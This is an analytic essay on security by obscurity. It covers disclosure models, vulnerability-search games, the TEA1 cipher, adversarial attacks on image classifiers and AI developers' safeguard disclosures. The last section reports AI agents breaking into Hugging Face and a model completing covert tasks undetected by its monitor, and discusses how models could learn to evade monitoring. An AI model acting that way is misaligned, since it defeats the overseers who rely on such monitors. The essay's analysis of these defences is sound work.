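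Most security specialists think openness helps more than it hurts. Steven Bellovin accepts that secrecy makes codebreaking harder, but he and Randy Bush wrote in 2002 that hiding a vulnerability makes people less likely to repair it and criminals more likely to exploit it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, cite this as the prevailing view, but add that it rests more on experience and anecdote than on theory or data. Data are hard to get because nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if its owner had kept it closed.

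A company can hide a product's design or a particular flaw it knows about. Attackers who read a published design still have to find its flaws, and publishing a flaw saves them that work. Arguments for openness often treat the two kinds of hiding as the same, although the evidence for each is different.

### How often an attacker can try

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, asked in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) why programmers believe "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers believe "loose lips sink ships." He thought each group was right about its own circumstances, and he sorted cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

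| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source | Public domain |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing | Military |

Much of the difference between the open-source and military cases comes from how often an attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it or sees it collapse will walk around it next time. Attacks on a walled city are rare and expensive, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times for almost nothing. The US military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, so a trick that worked against 999 of every 1,000 attacks would still have failed about ten times a month.

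Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and the designer has set traps on eleven of them that freeze the program permanently. An intruder with a single copy has one chance in twelve of choosing the open way. An intruder who can buy or pirate more copies can try each way in turn, and will need 6.5 attempts on average to find the open one. Aitel (2004) quotes an argument about this example in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list. Aitel had objected that an attacker could run the program as often as necessary without ever needing a second copy. Swire replied that this is not always possible, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's computer.

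Secrecy also lasts longer if attackers learn little from each attempt. They learn about a hidden pit when someone falls in, but a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Swire therefore thought openness suited firewalls and packaged software better than surveillance, such as systems that detect intruders. A defender using hidden surveillance must take care not to reveal it by acting on what it finds. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before the telegram became public, the British made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany would not suspect that its codes had been broken.

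A third consideration is how knowledge spreads among attackers and defenders. Hackers can post a successful method online for others to copy, though Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that many attackers were slow to pick up new methods and could not adapt them when a step failed. Defenders also need to spread fixes. An army knows who its own units are and can quietly order them to change a procedure, but Microsoft could not tell every user of its Outlook email program about a fix without hackers hearing of it too. A company that wants millions of users to install a fix therefore has to accept that attackers will learn something about the flaw.

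By Swire's explanation, secrecy helps some military systems more than others. He says hidden defences may work for a large air-defence network, because an attacker cannot rehearse the full attack. That reasoning fitted GMD better than Ukraine's Patriots in 2026, because Russia had been attacking the Patriots for three years. Defenders can restore the conditions of a first attack by changing the details the attacker has learned, as they do when they replace a key. Swire suggested shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy would not necessarily work on another, although this would make bugs harder to predict.

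His model does not estimate the size of any of these effects. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called his paper great but only "semi-mathematical", because it ranks its variables as high or low.

### Who goes looking for flaws

Park and Park modelled part of the argument as a game. The players search for flaws, and each is either well-meaning or malicious. Well-meaning players report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, while malicious players exploit or sell them. Systems are either open or closed. Examining an open system doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but examining a closed one reduces it by k, which includes the effort of working out an undocumented design and the risk that the company will sue.

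Each searcher picks one system without knowing what the others have chosen. If several pick the same system, the chance that searcher i finds the flaw first is

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ),

where s is a searcher's skill, w is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. If two searchers have weights of 3 and 1, the stronger one finds the flaw first 75% of the time. A searcher who is alone always finds it.

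In the simplest version there are two searchers, one open system and one closed system. Finding a flaw is worth V, and V is higher for malicious searchers, because criminals can earn far more from a flaw than a company will usually pay for a report. A searcher prefers the closed system when

V × (chance of winning the closed system − chance of winning the open system) > k.

Suppose the reward for winning, V, is 10 for a malicious searcher and 5 for a well-meaning one, and the extra effort of searching the closed system, k, is equivalent to 3. If less competition makes a searcher's chance of winning 40 percentage points higher on the closed system, the expected reward rises by 4 for the malicious searcher and 2 for the well-meaning one. Only the malicious searcher gains more than k, so only that searcher chooses the closed system. This *selection effect* raises the share of malicious searchers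 on closed systems, though it doesn't drive away every well-meaning one. It can fail if k is more than half of a malicious searcher's reward, because both searchers may then stay with the open system.

The larger version has many searchers, whose motivation varies within each group. Park and Park prove that with enough searchers, a malicious one is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, and a well-meaning one is less likely to.

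One of the paper's examples shows how large the effect can be. About 20 people are searching for a flaw, and one in five is malicious. A find is worth 2 on average to malicious searchers and 1 to well-meaning ones, though a few in each group value it much more. Examining the closed system costs 1. If everyone is equally skilled, a searcher has a 42% chance of finding the flaw first in the closed system and a 6% chance in the open one. Examining the closed system is therefore worthwhile only for searchers who value a find at more than about 2.7. About a quarter of the malicious searchers do, but only 7% of the well-meaning ones, so about one of the four malicious searchers and one of the 16 well-meaning searchers examine it. A malicious searcher finds the flaw first 43% of the time in the closed system and 17% of the time in the open one.

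The number of searchers needed depends on how differently the two groups value a find. Park and Park calculate that 28 searchers are enough in every setting they tried when malicious searchers value a find twice as much on average as the other group. If the averages are closer, at 2 and 1.9, the number can reach 4,303. These are cautious upper bounds, but a little-known product may not attract even 28 searchers.

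The result also assumes that some well-meaning searchers can examine open systems without effort, for instance because they come across flaws by accident. If examining a system takes everyone some effort, only the most motivated people will examine either kind of system as the number of searchers grows, and the mix of searchers may become the same for both. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer for realistic numbers of searchers, but their proof doesn't cover this case.

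They also assume that well-meaning and malicious searchers are equally skilled and face the same obstacles when examining a closed system. A company can reduce those obstacles mainly for people who will report what they find, without publishing anything, by promising not to sue honest researchers or by showing its code to reviewers it has vetted. Following JASON's advice to show the details of GMD to government laboratories but keep them from adversaries would have the same effect.

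### When nobody can repair the flaw

A well-meaning searcher who finds a flaw first protects the system only if someone then fixes it. Park and Park leave out what happens after discovery, but their model can be extended to a flaw that nobody can repair. In this extension, the 20 searchers and their choices are the same as before, and everyone who examines a system eventually finds the flaw. Attackers then learn of the flaw whenever at least one malicious searcher looks. If well-meaning searchers publish the flaw instead of keeping quiet, attackers also learn of it when only well-meaning searchers look.

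| Chance that attackers can use the flaw | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| The owner repairs any flaw that a well-meaning searcher finds first | 17% | 43% |
| Nobody can repair it, and well-meaning searchers keep quiet | 95% | 64% |
| Nobody can repair it, and well-meaning searchers publish it | almost 100% | 87% |

The ranking reverses when flaws are not repaired. Openness helps by bringing in more well-meaning searchers, but their work prevents nothing without repairs, so the closed system is safer because fewer people look at it. Swire's draft reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, reasoning that if defenders have patched every hole they can and one remains, telling people about it only helps attackers. A radar that cannot see low-flying missiles over the horizon has this kind of flaw, and so does a kill vehicle whose sensor cannot tell a warhead from a balloon.

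Even so, secrecy in this example fails more often than it succeeds. It also hides the flaw from customers who could have bought something else. The ciphers of TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces and infrastructure operators in many countries, show both problems. The standard dates from the 1990s, and manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see its encryption algorithms. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue published their findings after extracting the algorithms from a radio. One cipher, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key but internally reduced it to 32 bits. An eavesdropper therefore had to try about 4 billion keys instead of 10²⁴, few enough for an ordinary computer to try in minutes.

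TETRA radios were poorly suited to secrecy, in Swire's terms, because anyone could buy one and take as long as they liked to study it, and a discovery made on one radio applied to every other radio with the same cipher. Manufacturers could correct some of the other flaws with new software, but users of TEA1 had to switch to a different cipher or add a second layer of encryption. Midnight Blue waited more than a year after warning the authorities before it published, which gave users time to make these changes. The standards body later decided to publish the algorithms.

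As far as the public knew, the secret had lasted for over 25 years, but an intelligence service that had broken TEA1 earlier would have had no reason to announce it. A list of broken ciphers, like the record of famous raids, also leaves out the defences that worked.

### Attackers who cannot work everything out

In the model, a motivated attacker can do the work needed to understand a closed system. In *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic asks whether a defender could make that work much harder. Shannon assumed an enemy who knows the system and has unlimited computing power. Modern cryptographers dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power, and rely on problems that no real computer can solve in a useful time. But they still assume that the attacker will find and write any program that would break the system. Pavlovic calls this attacker an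 "omnipotent programmer" and argues that real attackers are also limited in their ability to find such programs.

Pavlovic proposes looking for "one-way programming", modelled on the one-way calculations used in cryptography, which are easy to do and very hard to undo. A defender could then write a program whose workings an attacker could not reconstruct in a reasonable time, even with a copy of it. He writes that this would be a powerful tool "if achieved". TEA1's designers had no such tool, since outsiders recovered the cipher from a radio.

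Pavlovic also argues that standard definitions of security make defence look more hopeless than it is, because they let an attacker probe the system and adapt but do not let the system study the attacker. A defender has to secure every way in to keep intruders out, but needs to notice only one sign of an intruder who is already inside. For example, if a network has 20 ways in and each is secure with 95% probability, all of them hold only 36% of the time. But an intruder who leaves 20 traces, each with a 5% chance of being noticed, is caught 64% of the time.

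The defender loses this advantage if intruders know which traces it looks for. This is a better reason for secrecy than making a design harder to understand, and it is consistent with Swire's point about cameras. A company could publish its code and still hide how it detects break-ins. It can also change which traces it looks for more easily than it can redesign a product.

### Attacks and repairs after a flaw is published

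Most measurements of the effects of disclosure concern known flaws, so they cannot show whether an open design is safer. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws whose details reached fewer people. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report.

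Software companies, like attackers, read public disclosures of flaws. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues reported that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, and that open-source developers released patches faster than developers of closed software.

Customers gain from the publication of a flaw only if it speeds up the patch more than it speeds up attacks. Suppose a company would take 100 days to release a patch for an unpublished flaw and 40 days for a published one, and that attacks on the unpublished flaw would begin on day 80. Without publication, customers would be exposed for 20 days. If publication brings the first attack forward to day 10, they are exposed for 30 days, even though the patch arrives 60 days earlier. If attacks begin on day 30, they are exposed for only 10 days. Customers who are slow to install the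 patch stay exposed for longer in every case.

These results support a common compromise, in which researchers tell the company first and publish once a patch is ready. In 2001, Swire described security professionals doing this and argued that it was justified because knowledge spreads slowly among attackers. The delay works only if attackers do not find the same flaw before the patch is ready.

### Cheaper searches with AI

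That delay may be getting riskier. Park and Park report that AI tools have made searching for flaws far more efficient and allowed many more people to do it. Humans still have to check the results and write and install the fixes, and the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. Park and Park cite an August 2026 post by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, "Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit ...". If he is right, a company can no longer safely announce a flaw while holding back the details.

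Park and Park think these changes would strengthen their case against secrecy. Well-meaning searchers may see less point in reporting flaws that nobody fixes, while malicious ones can turn a flaw into an attack more easily. This would widen the gap in motivation that produces the selection effect. But the backlog also weakens the assumption that reported flaws get fixed, because they remain unrepaired while they wait for a patch. Without that assumption, the open system can be the more dangerous one.

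AI could also make closed systems easier to examine, for example by reconstructing how a program works from its compiled form, the machine instructions that companies ship instead of readable code. If the effort needed to examine the closed system in the example with 20 searchers fell from 1 to 0.1, between six and seven people would examine it instead of two, and most of the newcomers would be well-meaning.

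| Closed system | Cost of 1 | Cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the flaw | 13% | less than 1% |
| A malicious searcher finds it first | 43% | 32% |
| At least one malicious searcher finds it eventually, if nobody can repair it | 64% | 88% |

The design would be much less likely to stay secret. An owner who patches quickly would still be better off than before, because well-meaning searchers would find more of the flaws first, but one who cannot patch would lose most of the protection that secrecy gave. Makers of radios, medical implants and industrial controllers that stay in use for decades are in this second position, so they need to plan how to replace a secret design before someone works it out.

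AI tools that make software easier to analyse matter less where attackers have no copy of it. A company that runs its software only on its own servers can limit how often outsiders probe it and watch for their attempts. The software in GMD's kill vehicle is even harder to reach, since a foreign government cannot buy an interceptor and has seen only a few tests. AI tools would help such a government work out the design sooner mainly if a spy or a careless contractor leaked the code, and they could then save it a great deal of time.

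## Experiments on attackers who know how a machine-learning model is defended

Attackers may not need a copy of a machine-learning model to work out how to fool it. Researchers can measure how much keeping a model secret protects it, because in a laboratory they decide what an attacker knows and then count how often the attack works. Most of these experiments use programs that recognise what is in a photograph.

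### Three levels of knowledge

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories such as "dog" or "cat". An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the attacker looks for an x′ that the classifier mislabels while

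|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set the limit ε at 4 or 8.

An attacker who has the model can calculate its *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit, and repeats these steps, sometimes thousands of times.

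Researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A *black-box* attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's answers. A *transfer* attacker has neither kind of access, and instead makes adversarial examples for a substitute model, usually trained on the same pictures, hoping they will also fool the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer attacks the most realistic, because companies guard their weights and can limit how many pictures an outsider submits.

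Their results suggest that hiding an undefended model's weights protects it very little. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, undefended models mislabelled 6% of unaltered pictures on average. The strongest transfer attack raised this to 98% without access to the models it was attacking.

### Defences that failed against informed attackers

Researchers have proposed many defences since adversarial examples became widely known in 2013. At first they tested most of them against fixed attacks designed before the defence existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, so attacks that followed the gradient failed to find adversarial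 examples that still existed.

Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for these defences and defeated six of them completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. These figures are for the defences alone, although some were meant to be combined with further training. One kind of defence cleaned up each picture with a step that had no usable gradient. Since cleaning was supposed to leave the picture almost unchanged, the attackers calculated the gradient as if that step did nothing, which was accurate enough for the attack to work.

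Other defences altered the picture or the model at random. The attackers knew the odds of each alteration but not which one the model would use, as in the games where a defender publishes its policy but hides the day's placement. Hiding the choice didn't protect the model because, unlike in the two-site example, a single attack could succeed against most of the possible alterations. The attackers could find a picture that fooled the model this way by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

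*Adversarial training*, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to label them correctly, held up better. A model trained this way still labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and Athalye and colleagues did not find that it relied on a useless gradient.

Adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, soon became the expected test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences and got past every one. Many of the researchers who designed these defences had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

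Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. Most of the defences added no protection, though the attacks did not reduce every model's accuracy to zero. But the study does show that outside researchers can find weaknesses in a defence by reading its source code, which was public or available on request for all thirteen. The researchers sent their results to the defences' designers, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

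### A standard test that everyone can see

Testing has since become more uniform. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public ranking of defended models and tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack was still the ranking's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in the ranking's main category, published between 2018 and 2024.

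A fixed test makes models easier to compare, but it also lets a designer build a defence that beats those four attacks and may fail against others. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to be tailored to the defence. The ranking's maintainers partly allow for this by flagging results that look unreliable and inviting outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Simple warning signs are not enough either. Athalye and colleagues had listed five symptoms of a useless gradient, and other researchers began to treat a defence without them as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that some defences with useless gradients do not show the symptoms.

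Adversarial training still withstands informed attackers better than most alternatives, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it works poorly on large models and against kinds of alteration that the training did not include. It also makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the collection Fenaux and colleagues assembled, defended CIFAR-10 models labelled 88% of unaltered pictures correctly on average, compared with 94% for undefended ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that even the narrow problem of small pixel changes is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that safeguards on language models are even harder to judge, because nobody can list every form an attack might take and companies often change their systems without notice.

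### What it costs to admit that a model is defended

In white-box tests, the attacker knows everything. Fenaux and colleagues studied a much smaller disclosure, in which the attacker learns only whether the target has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. The models were built for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the increase in error rate caused by the attacks, in percentage points, averaged over all nine.

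| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 19.3 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

Attackers did better on average when their substitute matched the target. The two did not need to have the same defence, and a strongly defended substitute was not reliably better than a weakly defended one. That last comparison used only ten models, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Two of the weaker attacks did not fit the pattern on ImageNet. Earlier studies had found signs that matching helps, and Fenaux and colleagues say their result reinforces those findings.

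They then treated the choice as a zero-sum game in which the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model and the attacker picks a substitute of either kind. Under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, the target mislabelled the following percentages of ImageNet pictures.

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

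A defender that announces its choice should choose the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%.

Suppose instead that the defender keeps its choice secret and deploys an undefended model with probability q. The expected error rates are

with an undefended substitute: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

with a defended substitute: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

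The two error rates are equal when 29.72q = 6.40, so q is about 21.5% and the error rate is 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses. The attacker should use a defended substitute about 95% of the time. Announcing the choice therefore raises the defender's error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%, a difference of 0.34 percentage points, or 17 of the 5,000 pictures that the researchers tested.

By comparison, using the right substitute against a defended model gains the attacker 36.41 − 30.01 = 6.40 points, about nineteen times as much. Announcing the defence helps the attacker so little because a sensible attacker would assume the model was defended and choose the defended substitute anyway.

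The secret mixture gains its 0.34 points only because undefended models are better at labelling ordinary pictures. Without any attack, defended ImageNet models mislabelled 28.34% of pictures and undefended ones 24.22%. An attacker with a defended substitute model added 8.07 points to the defended models' error rate and 10.62 to the undefended models'. A defender who cared only about the errors that attacks cause would therefore deploy the defended model every time, and would lose nothing by announcing it.

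The game also assumes that attackers alter every picture. If they altered only half, then by the same figures the defender would lose 0.61 points through openness. If they altered fewer than about 13%, the defender would do best to leave the model always undefended, and would lose nothing by saying so.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the nine attacks on both collections. Openness left the defender worse off by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. These counts are not evidence that openness is usually harmful, because in this game it can never help the defender. The study also does not report how much the figures would vary with a different selection of models.

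When the game let attackers choose their attack as well as their substitute, as real attackers can, openness gained them 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. An attacker who could use defended substitutes gained 4.22 points on ImageNet and 12.58 on CIFAR-10 over one limited to undefended substitutes. Earlier studies had used only undefended substitutes, so they greatly underestimated transfer attacks. Anyone can discover the advantage of defended substitutes by experimenting on public models, so a company cannot prevent that discovery by keeping quiet about its own model.

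### Announcing the odds instead of the choice

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. In their game, however, the open defender is at a disadvantage because it must use the same model every time and so cannot randomise. It could instead announce that it sends 21.5% of pictures, chosen at random, to an undefended model, and keep each draw secret. The attacker could still do no better than 36.07%, so by the minimax theorem the defender would lose nothing by being open. A company could likewise be open about its policy and still randomise.

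Randomising between the two models works only if the company runs both and the attacker can't tell which one will examine a picture. If attackers can submit the same altered picture repeatedly until it reaches a model it fools, randomising may make their task easier. They might also design a picture that fools both kinds of model, as Athalye and colleagues did against random defences. The game doesn't include attackers who combine the two kinds of substitute, so it doesn't show how well the mixture would protect against them.

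Customers might also object if a company left a fifth of its pictures undefended to gain a third of a percentage point. Fenaux and colleagues suggest mixing different defences instead. They expect this to work better if an attack on one defence rarely succeeds against another, but they did not test it.

The game also leaves out what the defender can learn from outsiders. A company that had adopted one of the defences broken in 2018 could have had a model that was right 0% of the time under attack, when adversarial training would have given it about 47%. Public testing revealed that difference, which is far larger than any loss from openness in the 18 cases. A company can get some of this benefit by publishing its method while keeping its weights private.

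### When people adjust to a rule they cannot see

Attackers create adversarial examples to make a classifier fail, but other people adjust to a classifier because they want a favourable decision, and many of them deserve one. A loan applicant, for example, may pay off a credit card because the bank's formula rewards it. Computer scientists call the problem of designing a rule that people will adjust to *strategic classification*, and they usually assume that everyone knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when a bank plans for these adjustments but keeps its rule secret, so applicants must guess it from other people's results.

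They define the *price of opacity* as

err(f, g) − err(f, f),

where f is the bank's rule, g is the applicants' guess at it, and err is the share of applicants that the bank classifies wrongly when they adjust to the second rule in the brackets. A positive price means that secrecy makes the bank's decisions less accurate.

In one of their simulations, applicants' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those with scores above 0 will repay. An applicant gains 2 from being approved and loses 1 for each point they add to their score, so nobody will add more than two points. A bank that knows this sets its threshold at 2. If the threshold is public, every applicant who will repay can reach it and no one else finds it worthwhile, so the bank makes no mistakes.

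Suppose the threshold is secret and applicants guess 1.9. Those with scores between 0 and 1.9 raise them to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing. The bank refuses both groups, 48% of all applicants. If they guess 2.1 instead, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the bank wrongly refuses 4%. A small error in the guess can cause a large error in the decisions because so many people aim for the same point. In the simulation, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and it stayed near 30 even when their guesses were quite accurate.

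Real applicants would probably aim a little higher to be safe, which would prevent many of the wrongful refusals. Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site, and simulated how the applicants would adjust. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions and by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site did worst, because they had less to learn from. The study measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk grades, so it doesn't show how many borrowers repaid.

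Hiding the rule can reduce accuracy or improve it. Secrecy changes the decision for some applicants, and each change either corrects a mistake the open rule would have made or creates a new one. If an open rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the decision for 12%, secrecy corrects at most 5% and creates mistakes for at least 7%. Ghalme and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that secrecy reduces accuracy whenever it changes more than twice as many decisions as the open rule gets wrong. Below that level, secrecy may improve accuracy, as it did in another of their simulations, even when applicants had learned the rule well.

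A bank that could predict applicants' guesses about its rule could adjust the rule to allow for them. But hiding the rule usually prevents the bank from knowing how applicants will guess. The rule may not stay secret, either. In Germany, volunteers pooled their credit records to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. In 2025, researchers were still studying whether to reveal such rules (*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*).

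The bank gains from openness because it and its creditworthy applicants want the same decision. An air force shares no such interest with the pilot of an incoming bomber, so the loan results provide little evidence about air defence. They apply better to rules that mostly govern honest people, such as customs checks or tests for fraud, where a secret rule can also catch people who were trying to comply.

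### Photographs and military targets

The results of the image experiments may not apply directly to the software that armed forces use to recognise vehicles, aircraft and missiles. Fenaux and colleagues altered digital files after the photographs had been taken. An army that wants to hide a tank usually can't edit the enemy's pictures, so it has to change the tank itself, with paint or netting that works from many distances and angles and in different weather. A change of 4 in 255 to a pixel might disappear in haze. Military systems may also use radar or heat sensors, which the experiments did not include.

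The substitute models in the experiments were also trained on the same public pictures as their targets, an advantage a foreign army might lack. Keeping military training pictures secret could therefore protect a recognition system more than hiding whether it has a defence. The experiments cannot show how much more, because the researchers never varied the pictures. An army may also never learn whether its camouflage fooled the software, while researchers can check every label the software assigns.

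In other ways the experiments make the defender's task too easy. They limit attackers to changes that people would hardly notice, but an army can cover a launcher with a tarpaulin or build a wooden copy, as Ukraine did. A model that resists tiny pixel changes may still fail against these. The error rates are also averages over thousands of pictures, so they do not show how easily an attacker could disguise one important target.

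The testing method used in these experiments applies to military systems better than the numerical results do. GMD's engineers knew the test decoys in advance, which made their tests even easier for the defender than the fixed attacks that the image defences had passed before they failed. An army testing its recognition software could instead follow JASON's advice for GMD and give a separate team full knowledge of the software, then have that team design disguises to fool it.

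## What AI developers publish and withhold about their safeguards

Companies that sell access to large language models face real attackers and also have to decide how much to reveal about their defences. A *safeguard* is a measure, such as a filter, a monitor or an access limit, that a developer puts around a model to prevent misuse or harm. Developers describe their safeguards in *system cards*, which they publish with new models, and in safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to handle the most serious risks.

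### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these limits for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

Anthropic explains how its cybersecurity filter works. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and flags those related to hacking. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether the filter blocks them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic trained the filter partly on attacks generated by its own automated testing tools.

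According to the card, Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off wrote working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser's code in 245 of 250 trials. With safeguards on, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to do about as well on such tasks as Opus 4.8, because the filter consistently triggered during the tests. But the test tasks are not disguised as harmless work, so they resemble the fixed attacks that image defences withstood before informed attackers broke those defences. Anthropic separately tests how well the filter resists people trying to bypass it, and calls bypassing it "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It also admits that the filter blocks some harmless work.

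OpenAI described the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model in broader terms shortly before release. It said it had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that general users can use Astra to review code for weaknesses but not to write attacks. Trusted users will eventually be allowed to do more.

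OpenAI also said, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented an earlier incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An outsider would need the records of those tests to check the claim. In its summary of the Astra system card, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. A customer also needs the absolute failure rates, since a drop from 20% to 10% halves the rate just as a drop from 2% to 1% does.

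*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that companies across the industry described their safeguards in general terms but published little evidence of how well they worked. None gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the safeguards.

An attacker would learn fairly little from a filter's published error rates. They show roughly how hard the filter is to beat but not which requests it misses, much as a published patrol policy gives the odds of meeting a patrol but not where the patrols are that day. For example, a filter might stop 99% of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million requests it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. Customers would want to know about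 those 1,000 requests, and a regulator would want to know about the one harmful request that got through.

### Three questions to ask about each detail

A developer can use three tests to decide whether to publish a detail of its safeguards. If users can discover the detail by using the system, hiding it achieves little. If the developer can easily change it after exposure, it works somewhat like a cryptographic key, and a leak does limited harm. If outsiders who knew the detail would find and report faults, keeping it secret means losing those reports.

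| Detail | Can users discover it? | Can the developer change it cheaply? | Would outsiders report faults? | Who should know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists | Yes, when it blocks them | No | Yes | Everyone |
| The exact threshold for blocking | Only roughly | Yes, within limits | They can report wrong decisions without it | Staff and vetted testers |
| Held-out safety tests | Only if they leak | No | Yes, if they can read them | A few reviewers |
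| Access rules | Mostly, by applying | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Model weights | No | No | Yes, but fixes may not reach every copy | Depends on what the model can do without safeguards |

Anyone a filter blocks can easily tell that it exists, and a patient user can estimate how often it triggers. The commentator Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's filters triggered on 5% of one benchmark for that model, down from 42%. Anyone who ran the benchmark could have measured this.

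The threshold is the score at which a filter blocks a conversation. Anthropic says it regularly updates its filters in response to how people use its models, so a leaked threshold may soon be out of date. But a threshold is harder to replace than a key, because any random key works as well as another, while lowering the threshold blocks more harmless work and raising it lets more harmful requests through. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic disclosed only that it had chosen a wide safety margin, which is enough for customers to know to expect unnecessary blocks.

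Legitimate users need to know the access rules. Anthropic offers verified security workers fewer restrictions, but Zvi understood from reports that Hugging Face had used only the ordinary commercial version of Claude to respond to the attack on it, which surprised him. An attacker can read the same rules and apply under a false identity, so the identity checks have to work even when applicants know what the checks are.

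Some safeguards protect against the model itself. Anthropic has disclosed that its main system for reviewing past activity now uses Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor. In a test called LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed covert tasks undetected by that monitor 22% of the time when it answered without reasoning first, and 13.9% of the time when it reasoned. These figures help outsiders judge the monitor. But Anthropic trains its models partly on public internet text, so a later model could learn from this disclosure which monitor to expect. There is no public evidence that this has helped a model evade monitoring.

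### Why published weights cannot be recalled

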